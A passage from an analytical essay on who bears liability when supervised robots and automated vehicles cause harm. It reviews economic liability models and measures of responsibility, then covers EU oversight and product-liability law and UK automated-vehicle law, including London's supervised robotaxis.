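*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which is built on such a test. If the person operating the robot was careless and the victim wasn't, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show that the robot had a defect. The rule has three versions, which differ in what happens when the operator and the victim were both careless.

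Their model has three parties. The operator is anyone with some control over the robot, from a person who can override it to one who only reads its warning messages, so it merges the supervisor with the operating company. The manufacturer likewise includes its programmers. They write the total cost to society as

(wz/r) × p(x, y) × L + wx + zy + r

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does whatever exposes them to it, x and y are the care that each takes, p is the chance of an accident at those levels of care, L is the loss and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Dividing by r means that research makes every trip safer, however many trips there are. The manufacturer should go on spending until another pound of research saves only a pound of harm, which happens when wzpL/r² = 1. If wzpL came to 4 million, for example, the right amount of research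 would be 2,000, leaving an expected harm of 2,000.

Under this rule, the operator and the victim take proper care to avoid paying. The manufacturer knows this and expects to pay for the remaining accidents, so it does the right amount of research.

The rule also solves the delivery example. Suppose the court expects a supervisor to catch 80% of errors. Her side spends the £8, because otherwise it would pay for all the harm. The manufacturer then faces £20 of harm a trip, so it spends £9 on improving the robot, which cuts the harm to £10. Both sides take precautions, and the total cost is £27 a trip. If 60% is the best anyone could do, the court expects only 60%, and the manufacturer faces £40 of harm a trip and still spends the £9.

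This result depends on the court knowing what the supervisor could have done. If it expects 80% from someone who can only manage 60%, her side always pays, the manufacturer never does, and the total goes back to £40. This example expresses Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone in monetary terms.

Courts could easily make this mistake, because they see one missed error and not the supervisor's catch rate. If half of all supervisors catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 60%, the better supervisors account for a third of the missed errors. Guerra and colleagues leave imperfect information about care to later work and say their rule is untested because no legal system uses it.

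The model also doesn't fit an individual employee very well. Suppose the supervisor has £5,000 in savings and no employer standing behind her. If she doesn't improve, she has a 4 in 10,000 chance of losing her savings on each trip. That is an expected loss of £2 a trip, so spending £8 to improve makes no financial sense. Guerra and colleagues say the efficiency of their rule doesn't depend on the operator's assets. That is fair for accidents in which the operator was careful, since the manufacturer pays for those, but it is doubtful that the rule would make an operator with few assets careful in the first place. The employer can afford the £100,000 and can also change the shifts, so liability has to reach the employer to have much effect.

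The law could instead leave the remaining losses with the operating company, and let it look for safer robots. In the 33% case, a company whose supervisors can't improve would gain £13.40 a trip from a robot with half the errors, so it would be willing to pay the manufacturer's £9 itself. But it would struggle to tell which robot it was getting. In a 1,000-trip trial, the chance of seeing no errors would be 37% with the ordinary robot and 61% with the better one. This is roughly why Guerra and colleagues prefer to leave the losses with the manufacturer, which can easily measure how much a customer uses its robots, whereas buyers can't easily judge how safe a robot is.

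Measuring use matters because the rule leads careful operators, who expect to pay nothing for accidents, to use their robots too much. Suppose a company makes £6 profit on a delivery that causes £10 of expected harm. It will run the trip, although this leaves society worse off overall. The proposed solution is for the manufacturer to charge a fee for each use equal to the expected harm, here £10, which stops the trip. When victims have no contract with the manufacturer or the operator, nothing similar makes them limit their own exposure.

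A manufacturer that pays for an accident unless the operator was careless wants proof of carelessness. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to fit robots with recorders such as dashcams and decision logs, and they count this as an advantage because victims often can't get such evidence themselves. But the manufacturer chooses what to record, and it has a stronger reason to film the supervisor's eyes than to log warnings that came too late.

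### When both sides own a robot

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, models a future in which every car drives itself. He assumes that each accident involves two cars, both owners lose the same amount, buyers know how safe each car is, and manufacturers compete on price and can see how far each car travels. Under these assumptions, making manufacturers strictly liable for harm to the other car has the same effect as having no liability.

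In his example, two owners each lose $25,000 in a collision, so an accident costs $50,000 in total. Their cars come close enough to collide 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of an accident each time, so they can expect 0.15 accidents a year. If one owner spends another $1,000 on safety, the chance falls to 0.25% and the expected number of accidents falls by 0.025. This saves an expected 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 cost. But without liability the owner counts only his own expected loss, which falls by $625, so he doesn't spend the $1,000.

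Strict liability doesn't change the car owner's decision. His car's manufacturer pays the other owner's $25,000 loss and recovers it from him through a per-mile fee. The other manufacturer pays him for his own $25,000 loss. He still pays $25,000 per accident. He also drives too much, because another 1,000 miles adds $750 of expected harm but costs him only $375.

Shavell's remedy is to have the manufacturers pay the state instead of the victims. Each owner then bears his own loss plus the fee for the other owner's loss, a total of $50,000, and he chooses the right car and the right mileage. The owners can insure themselves against their own losses. Both sides save money if they hide an accident, but Shavell thinks this problem is manageable for self-driving cars, because electronic systems will record their movements and the state can require reports.

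He is less keen on rules that depend on the manufacturer's fault. Such rules could lead manufacturers to build safe enough cars, but people would still travel too far, and courts wouldn't know what standard of safety to require. A judge can't easily work out whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, but a manufacturer that pays for every accident has a reason to find out.

The result doesn't fully apply to supervised robots. It depends on each party both causing and suffering harm, and a warehouse robot that breaks a man's leg is usually undamaged. For accidents with a separate injurer and victim, Shavell says that ordinary strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, may work tolerably well. He expects his rule to bring a modest gain in such accidents, and the temptation to hide them to be harder to deal with.

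One of his more general points is useful for supervision, though. If everyone involved in an accident pays the whole loss, each of them has the right incentive, whatever kind of machine it is. In the delivery example, that means charging both the manufacturer and the operating company £100,000 for every uncaught error. The manufacturer saves at least £10 by spending £9, the company saves at least £10 by spending £8, and the total cost is £27. No court has to decide how good a supervisor should be. The payments come to twice the harm, so one could go to the victim and the other to the state. But a company that could lose £100,000 over one error would have a good reason not to report it.

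### Drivers who relax around careful cars

A safer machine can also make people less careful. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model this as a three-level game. A lawmaker first decides how strictly to judge each side, and then a single manufacturer decides how good its cars' sensors will be. Finally, human drivers, who know whether the car they are meeting is automated, decide how carefully to drive.

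When an automated car and a human driver crash, the human's share of the loss is

(σH/cH) ÷ (σH/cH + σA/cA)

where cH and cA are the care taken by the human and the automated car, and σH and σA are the standards that the law sets for them. If the standards are equal and the automated car is twice as careful, the human pays two thirds. If the lawmaker then halves the standard for humans, each side pays half.

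In the main simulation, the manufacturer fits better sensors as automated cars become more common, until they make up about 70% of traffic. After that it spends slightly less on each car's sensors, because it has many more cars to equip and most other cars on the road are already careful. Human drivers become less careful as the automated cars improve, and they are always less careful around automated cars than around other human drivers. Crashes still become rarer overall. The best rule for the lawmaker is stricter on human drivers until more than half of cars are automated, and stricter on manufacturers after that.

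Below the halfway point, the rule that minimises total cost leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because the lawmaker also counts the cost of precautions. When Di and colleagues model a manufacturer that cares mostly about the price of its sensors, the automated cars become less careful than the human drivers, and adding more of them increases crashes until they make up about 40% of traffic.

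These are illustrations more than forecasts, because the authors chose the numbers partly to give the game a single solution. The authors also compare their crash rates with real data, but they misstate the rate for 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents as 0.08, when it is about 0.008.

The humans in the game are other road users. Di and colleagues leave out Level 2 and Level 3 cars because modelling them requires a deep understanding of how people and machines interact. Nobody in the model supervises a car, but supervisors do appear in the data, since Di and colleagues estimate a crash rate for Waymo's cars by dividing 25 collisions by 9,359 occasions when a human had to intervene.

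A supervisor might well relax in the same way. If the manufacturer halved the delivery robot's errors and the supervisor's catch rate then fell from 60% to 20%, the expected harm would be 0.0005 × 0.8 × £100,000, which is £40 again, so the £9 would not have reduced it.

### Scoring each person's part in the harm

Economists can say who should pay without settling how much each person contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure contributions. The usual test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. They also count an act as a cause if the harm would have depended on it after some other facts had changed, and they score it by how many changes that takes:

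degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes. If a candidate wins 11–0, one supporter's vote becomes decisive only after five others have switched sides, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter scores 1.

When the delivery robot makes an error and the supervisor misses it, the harm would have been prevented if either the robot had not erred or the supervisor had caught the error. So k = 0 for both the error and the miss, and both score 1. In the warehouse, the engineer and the planner each made a separate decision that was enough to leave the minder too little time. They score 1/2 each, because changing one's decision would have mattered only if the other's had also been different.

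The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a court can't use them as percentages of fault. Adding supervisors doesn't dilute the score either. If three people watch the robot and any of them could have stopped it, all three score 1. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. It would have held without either load, so each person scores 1 (Chockler and Halpern give 1/2, apparently by mistake), though most people would blame the first one more. They suggest weighting the contributions, but their weighted formula would still give both people 1 here, because each load is decisive without any other change.

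A supervisor can also score 1 for failing to press a button that nobody could have pressed in time, as long as pressing it would have stopped the robot. Chockler and Halpern let whoever builds the model rule out unreasonable possibilities, but the score then depends on that person's judgment of what was reasonable, which is usually what the parties are arguing about.

Their measure of blame takes account of what she knew. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations she thought possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was:

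degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

Suppose the supervisor looks away for a whole trip, and she would certainly have caught an error if she had been watching. She knows that the robot makes an error on one trip in 1,000. Looking away scores 1 on a trip with an error and 0 on any other, so her degree of blame is 0.001. If a warning light was on, and she knew that half of such warnings come before a real error, her degree of blame is 0.5.

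After an accident, people can easily forget which number applies. Once they know that the robot made an error on that trip, the figure based on that knowledge is 1, which is a thousand times higher. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether to use what the person knew beforehand, what she should have known or what she knew afterwards. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 based on what he knew, but high based on what he should have known. For a supervisor, the figure based on what she should have known depends a good deal on her training and on whether the manufacturer told her how the robot fails.

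### Measuring how much the supervisor changes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that scores of the 1/(k + 1) kind look back at one known event. Someone designing a system needs to know how much difference the human will make on average. They measure this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Their measure is

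responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. What remains is the human's contribution. If the outcome always follows from what the machine did, the human scores 0.

For the delivery robot, let Y be whether the robot made an error on a trip. After an error, there is a 40% chance of harm, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Errors happen on one trip in 1,000, so on average 0.00097 bits remain once Y is known. The chance of harm on any trip is 0.0004, which gives 0.0051 bits of uncertainty in total. The supervisor's responsibility is 0.00097 ÷ 0.0051, or about 19%. If she catches 80% of the errors, her responsibility rises to about 26%.

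Results like this lead Douer and Meyer to conclude that the human's share is often low even when she has major functions. They call policies of keeping humans in the loop and ensuring meaningful human control misleading, because such policies don't address how much the human changes the outcome. This is a serious problem for a law that requires a supervisor so that somebody is responsible, because she may be answerable for all of an outcome that she mostly didn't determine.

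Douer and Meyer also tested the measure in laboratory experiments, in which people sorted items on a screen with the help of automated aids of varying quality. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants actually contributed and how responsible they felt. However, people who were bad at the task relied too little on aids that were better than they were, and so took on more responsibility than they should have. Stopping a moving robot is a very different task, so these results may not carry over to it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents a worked demonstration of the model as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to future work.

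The measure captures how much influence a person has, but not whether that influence does any good. Suppose a weapon proposes to fire in half of all cases and an operator can veto each shot. His responsibility is 62% if he decides by tossing a coin, but only 14% if he studies each case and vetoes the 5% of proposed shots that are mistakes. The model also ignores time and assumes that people and machines behave the same way from day to day, so an operator who is alert in the morning and exhausted by mid-afternoon has to be represented by an average.

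Neither measure covers people's intentions or whether they could reasonably have acted differently. They also don't deal well with the operating company's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure can include the company's decision to give one minder six screens, but if the injury wouldn't have happened with one screen, that decision scores 1, the same as everything else. Douer and Meyer's measure divides responsibility between a human and a machine, so it assigns the 81% that doesn't belong to the delivery robot's supervisor to the robot, which can't pay compensation. A court has to use the law to divide that share between the manufacturer and the company that bought the robot.

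## Laws that require oversight and laws that make producers pay

European Union law deals with supervision and compensation separately. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation require companies to make robots that people can supervise, and in some cases to provide a suitable supervisor. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone, and its new version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

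### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its oversight duties apply to systems classed as high-risk. They fall on the provider, which develops the system and is usually the manufacturer, and on the deployer, the company that operates it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does or recommends without enough checking. The provider can build these measures into the machine, leave some for the deployer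 to carry out, or do both.

The provider only has to do this "as appropriate and proportionate", and there is no minimum time to react. The warehouse minder has a stop button, but a provider would struggle to argue that she can effectively oversee the robot when she has a second and a half to press it. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either, if Ben Green is right that people generally can't do what oversight rules expect of them.

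The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. A company that disciplines minders for halting the line would probably break this article, because it hasn't given them real authority. But deployers can organise their own staff as they choose, so one person could lawfully watch six machines unless the provider's instructions rule it out or a regulator decides that nobody could oversee that many properly.

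### Which robots the duties cover

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as identifying faces at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A company can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from both articles for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

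The Omnibus also stopped both articles from applying directly to most industrial robots. It added machinery to a list of products, such as cars and civil aircraft, to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 is among those it must copy, but it does not have to copy Article 26. The manufacturer of a warehouse robot that learns will therefore have to make it possible to supervise, but AI law won't require the warehouse to choose a competent supervisor or let her stop the robot. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train their staff, but its duties are more general.

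| Robot | Design for oversight (Article 14) | Competent supervisors (Article 26) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that detects people with AI | Through equivalent rules in the Machinery Regulation | No equivalent required | 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with AI safety functions | Yes, unless the Commission decides that medical device law already gives equal protection | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
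| Security robot that identifies faces | Yes, and normally two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

A robot that only follows hand-written rules mostly falls outside the AI Act, as does some AI inside robots. For example, software that only plans quicker routes is not a safety component just because it runs on a robot, but it is one if its failure would endanger people.

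### Supervising mobile robots

The Machinery Regulation's own rules on supervision apply to mobile robots from January 2027, whether or not the robots use AI. The European Union (2026) defines the supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, and supervision as remote surveillance that need not be constant. A supervisor who looks at another screen is therefore not necessarily failing at her job.

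Where a robot needs a supervisory function, the manufacturer must limit it to letting a supervisor stop the robot, start it, and move it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to run while the function is switched off. The supervisor can give these orders only when she can see the robot and its working area, directly or on a screen, and when its protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule would disable her stop button when a safety sensor failed, which is when she would need it most. The drafters probably meant it to apply only to starting and moving the robot.

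The robot must also send her enough information for a complete and accurate view of its movements, and alert her to dangers that need her intervention. But it can't alert her to a worker it hasn't detected. The regulation partly deals with this by relying mainly on the machine, whose control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. Depending on the risk, the robot must also work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both. When the warehouse robot fails to detect the worker, the manufacturer may therefore have broken a safety rule, whatever the minder was doing.

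### Whether the supervisor is liable

None of these rules makes an employed supervisor personally liable. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 binds the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", according to VDE, a German engineering association. An employee uses the robot under her employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer. A surgeon in private practice who owned a robot could be both deployer and supervisor.

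Fines for breaking either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They apply to "operators", the Act's term for providers, deployers, importers and similar businesses rather than the person at the controls. The Machinery Regulation likewise puts its duties on manufacturers and sellers.

A supervisor can still be negligent under national law, or even commit a crime, and a company's compliance with Article 26 will matter as evidence. If a hospital's records show that it trained a supervisor, gave her authority and supported her, she loses her best excuses. Records that fail to show this count against the hospital.

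Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human supervisor, which help to show what lawmakers wanted one for. Two fit these laws well. In a corrective role, the person fixes errors, adapts the system's output to the situation, or counters its biases. In a resilience role, she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. Article 14 gives her both roles. The Machinery Regulation gives her almost only the second, since she can stop or park a robot but can't correct its decisions. The double check on face recognition also adds a third role, friction, by deliberately slowing the system down.

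These texts don't mention the accountability role, in which a person is there so that someone can be held liable. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supervisor may still be held liable, but that would be because national courts applied ordinary negligence law to the person these rules require.

Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. Together, Articles 14 and 26 come fairly close to that, because Article 14 covers the controls and Article 26 covers the staff, but the Omnibus separates the two articles for machinery.

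### Strict liability for robots and their software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers compensation for damage caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market. Liability is strict, but an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

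Software now counts as a product, whether it is inside the robot or on a distant server. An injured person can therefore sue the robot's manufacturer, the developer of a defective program that the manufacturer built into it, or both. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. In Matthias's example of the robot dog that learned to gallop and ran into a child, the manufacturer would normally have to pay, even if no engineer deserved blame.

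The directive takes effect through national laws. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing it into national law by early November, and 13 of the 27 member states had reported no significant progress. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

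### One driver's claim

Suppose a warehouse in Croatia buys a new robot in March 2027 from a manufacturer outside the EU. In June the manufacturer sends it a software update. In July the robot hits a visiting lorry driver and breaks his leg, and his losses come to €200,000. The minder was watching the right screen but had only a second and a half to act. His claim would go like this:

1. He chooses whom to sue. Besides the manufacturer, he can sue the company that imported the robot into the EU or the manufacturer's authorised representative there. If he can't identify any liable business in the EU, he can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month.
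2. He asks for evidence. Once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible, perhaps with a video of the robot failing to slow down, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence that it holds. This might include test results and records of the June update. The court can require an easily understandable version, and it can protect trade secrets.
3. He proves the defect. The court presumes one if the defendant withholds the evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The Machinery Regulation's rule on detecting people is a rule of that kind. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect is likely.
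4. He proves that the defect caused the injury. The court presumes this if the injury is typical of the defect, and a broken leg is what one would expect from a robot that can't detect people.
5. The manufacturer replies. It can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't escape by proving that the defect arrived with the June update, because it controlled the update. In most countries it can escape by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.
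6. He collects the money. Businesses liable for the same injury are each liable for all of it, so he can claim the full €200,000 from any one of them.

Several of these steps are uncertain. The law firm Jones Day points out that the directive doesn't define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a detector that misses one person in ten thousand may not be comparable. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions, which makes the presumption easier to use. Finland's draft also rejects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it.

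The second step has a gap that matters more for supervised robots. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, but the camera footage and the minder's rota belong to the warehouse, which isn't a defendant in this case. The driver has to rely on national procedure to get them. He has three years to sue, but Article 26 only requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and it doesn't cover warehouse robots.

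The manufacturer is responsible for the robot's software as long as it can update the robot. It is liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the robot safe, but not for the warehouse's failure to install a security update it supplied. If the robot was already defective when it was sold, though, the warehouse's failure to install a later update shouldn't excuse the manufacturer.

### The same claim when the supervisor made a mistake

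Suppose the robot had sounded an alarm for fifteen seconds while the minder was on her phone. The driver would still get €200,000 from the manufacturer. Under the directive, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what a business owes for a defective product, and the minder is a third party to the driver. The 1985 directive had the same rule.

The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money under national law. If a court held the warehouse 40% responsible because of the minder's mistake, the manufacturer would get back €80,000 and bear €120,000. If the warehouse was bankrupt, the manufacturer would bear all of it. If each party had to pay only its own share, the driver would lose the €80,000 instead.

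The operator's inattention could even help to prove that the robot was defective. Courts deciding how safe a product should be must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and in the European Union this includes a machine user's lapses of concentration. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore has a weak defence if its robot is safe only when someone watches it constantly, even if the manual tells the operator to do so. Guerra and colleagues propose nearly the reverse rule, which clears the manufacturer if the operator was careless.

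If the supervisor is the one who gets hurt, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation when she was also at fault. If the robot had run into the minder while she was on her phone, she could have lost some or all of her claim. The same applies to a motorist hurt while supervising her own partly automated car, whereas a pedestrian hurt in the same crash could be compensated in full.

### When the robot isn't defective

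The directive doesn't help much when the operating company is at fault. Suppose the warehouse keeps its robots in a fenced area, and the minder lets the driver in with a maintenance key that switches off the gate's sensor. Unless the design made this too easy, the robot probably isn't defective. The driver has to show that the minder was careless, and if he does, the warehouse will normally pay as her employer. Supervision makes accountability easier here because the driver can identify the minder, prove what she did and claim from a company that can pay. She also had enough control to deserve the blame.

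The driver is in a worse position if the minder did her best but the warehouse had given her too many robots to watch. He must prove that the staffing was negligent, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help with claims like this. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in negligence cases and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the system did. It covered operating companies as well as providers. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, while reconsidering whether it was regulating too much (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Negligence claims remain a matter for national law, so the driver has much stronger legal tools against the manufacturer than against the company that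 decided how many robots one person should watch.

A company that operates robots can become liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a robot, builds robots for its own use, or changes a robot so much that the law treats it as a new product. For example, retraining the system that detects people could count as such a change if it creates a new danger.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. Northern Ireland has to follow the new one, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September 2026.

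The 1987 Act covers most robots. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises a statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, concludes that strict liability typically applies to AI only inside a physical product. The Act covers a warehouse robot, but it may not cover a separate program that the warehouse rents to direct its robots.

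In October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed changing this. Its *Product liability* proposals would treat software and AI systems as products however customers receive them. The proposals on evidence probably matter more for people injured by robots, since the Commission says that claimants may face significant hurdles in proving a defect and its effects. It suggests a rebuttable presumption of defect, together with a way of sharing the risk, in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties". That threshold sounds at least as demanding as the EU's. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government will then have to decide whether to legislate.

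For now, English law gives an injured person a reason to accuse the supervisor. SCL explains that an employer can't be liable for an AI system's mistakes as it is for a negligent employee's, because the system isn't a legal person. A visitor who can't prove that the robot was defective may therefore need to prove that the supervisor was careless. He could instead sue the company for employing too few people, but it is usually easier to prove that one person missed an alarm.

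## Traffic laws for automated vehicles

A visitor hurt by a warehouse robot in England may have to prove that the robot's supervisor was careless. Someone hurt by a car that was driving itself has an easier claim. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The rule also protects people inside the car.

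Suppose such a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out without looking, causing him £100,000 in losses, and a court thinks he was 25% to blame. The 2018 Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault, so the court can weigh that against the pedestrian's own fault and award him £75,000. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to him, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. The insurer therefore has to hire the software experts, which it can afford to do. If it can't prove a defect, it bears the loss, and the manufacturer loses money only if higher premiums put buyers off.

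The rule has some exceptions. An insurer may refuse to pay a policyholder for her own injuries if she made software changes her policy prohibits, or ignored an update she knew was critical to safety. The person in charge of the car also gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to her carelessness in letting it drive itself at the wrong time.

The rule applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the transport secretary, and only while they are driving themselves. A vehicle is driving itself if it "is not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored, by an individual".

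### London's supervised robotaxis

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in cars that Wayve's software drives while a licensed driver sits at the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, says the safety driver's presence appears to rule out the insurer's strict liability, though this depends on how the car is operating and what the driver has to do. Strict liability doesn't apply to the insurer of these cars, but the safety driver's presence isn't the main reason.

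The first obstacle is that the insurer rule covers only vehicles the transport secretary has listed as automated. *Automated vehicles* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) reported in June that the list was empty. In August Transport for London approved up to 15 of Wayve's cars as private hire vehicles rather than automated ones, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Unless the transport secretary has listed them since, the rule can't apply to them, whoever is in the driving seat.

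If they were listed, a court would have to decide whether they need monitoring. The 2018 Act doesn't define "need", which could mean two things:

- The car can't drive safely without a person watching. This seems to be true of the London cars for now. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the person at the wheel briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.
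- The law requires a person to watch. This is true as well. Highways Magazine quotes Transport for London's condition that a licensed driver be on board to "oversee the trip and provide support or take over driving if needed".

The London cars fail the test on both readings. The two readings would give different results if the software became good enough to drive alone while the licence still required a supervisor. On the second reading, the insurer would avoid strict liability only because the regulator had insisted on an extra precaution. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. Under it, a listed car that needed no supervision would still be driving itself even if its owner put an attendant in the front seat to reassure passengers.

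Some victims could be worse off if they are hit by a supervised robotaxi than by a car with an ordinary driver or no driver. Suppose a car turns left across a cyclist and breaks her pelvis. If a minicab driver made the turn without looking, he was careless and his insurer pays. If a listed driverless car made it, its insurer pays without any argument about fault. But if a supervised robotaxi made it and the safety driver had one second to react, he may not have been careless. The cyclist then has to prove that the car was defective or that one of the companies was careless.

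A court could help the cyclist by holding the safety driver responsible for whatever the car did. She would then be paid, because compulsory motor insurance covers a driver's liability. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), government guidance for police and other emergency services, covers driverless pilots but adds that anyone who controls or oversees such a car as a safety driver should expect to be "liable for the actions of the vehicle as a driver". However, guidance doesn't bind a court, and the court would be blaming someone who had no real chance to prevent the crash.

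The safety driver is at greater legal risk when the car commits a traffic offence. Speeding and running a red light can be punished without proof of carelessness, so he could get penalty points for a speed the software set, and could lose his job if he gets enough of them. The Next Web reports that the licensed driver is legally responsible for the car throughout every journey.

The 2023 edition of the government's *Code of Practice* for road trials makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation in both manual and automated modes. It makes the organisers responsible for running the trial safely, and expects them to train drivers, guard against fatigue and consider using two drivers at once. The Department for Transport revised the requirements for safety drivers in June 2026. The code isn't law, but failing to follow it may count against a company in court. If the London driver was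 exhausted after a long shift, the cyclist might have a good claim against whoever set the driver's hours.

Companies have been able to apply to run driverless taxis in Great Britain since spring 2026. A company asks the transport secretary to list its cars and applies for a passenger service permit, which replaces taxi and private hire licensing. Under the pilot guidance, liability may fall on the company running the pilot, the insurer or both. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no company had used the permit route by September. Waymo told AFP at the time that it hoped to run cars with nobody behind the wheel by the end of the year.

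### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace the list with a system of authorisation. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. A public register will record its name, so a victim can look up which of several firms answers to the regulator for the software.

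A vehicle with no responsible person inside also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The 2024 Act calls these journeys "overseen", which means only that the operator is subject to the licensing rules. The Act doesn't require a person to watch each car, although the regulations could.

Software can't commit a crime, so the 2024 Act uses a substitute called a traffic infraction. An automated car commits one by doing something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Regulators must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, so running a red light counts but an offence that requires intent doesn't. The government can order the self-driving entity to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can't use these powers against the entity if the licensed operator's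 failure was the only cause, but it can penalise the operator for breaking the rules that apply to operators.

These sanctions are civil, even if the infraction kills someone. The Act's serious crimes for companies concern information. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding information they require, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Regulations may also make a company nominate an individual to answer for its information. That person must consent, and has a defence if she took all reasonable precautions. This is much fairer than the open-ended responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for military officers, because she answers for something she can check.

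If the car kills somebody even though the company was honest and careful, there may be no one to convict, but the victim's family would still have a claim against the insurer. The Act therefore allows for cases where no one is blamed, but it is meant to ensure that somebody pays and that somebody has to fix the car.

### The person who may have to take over

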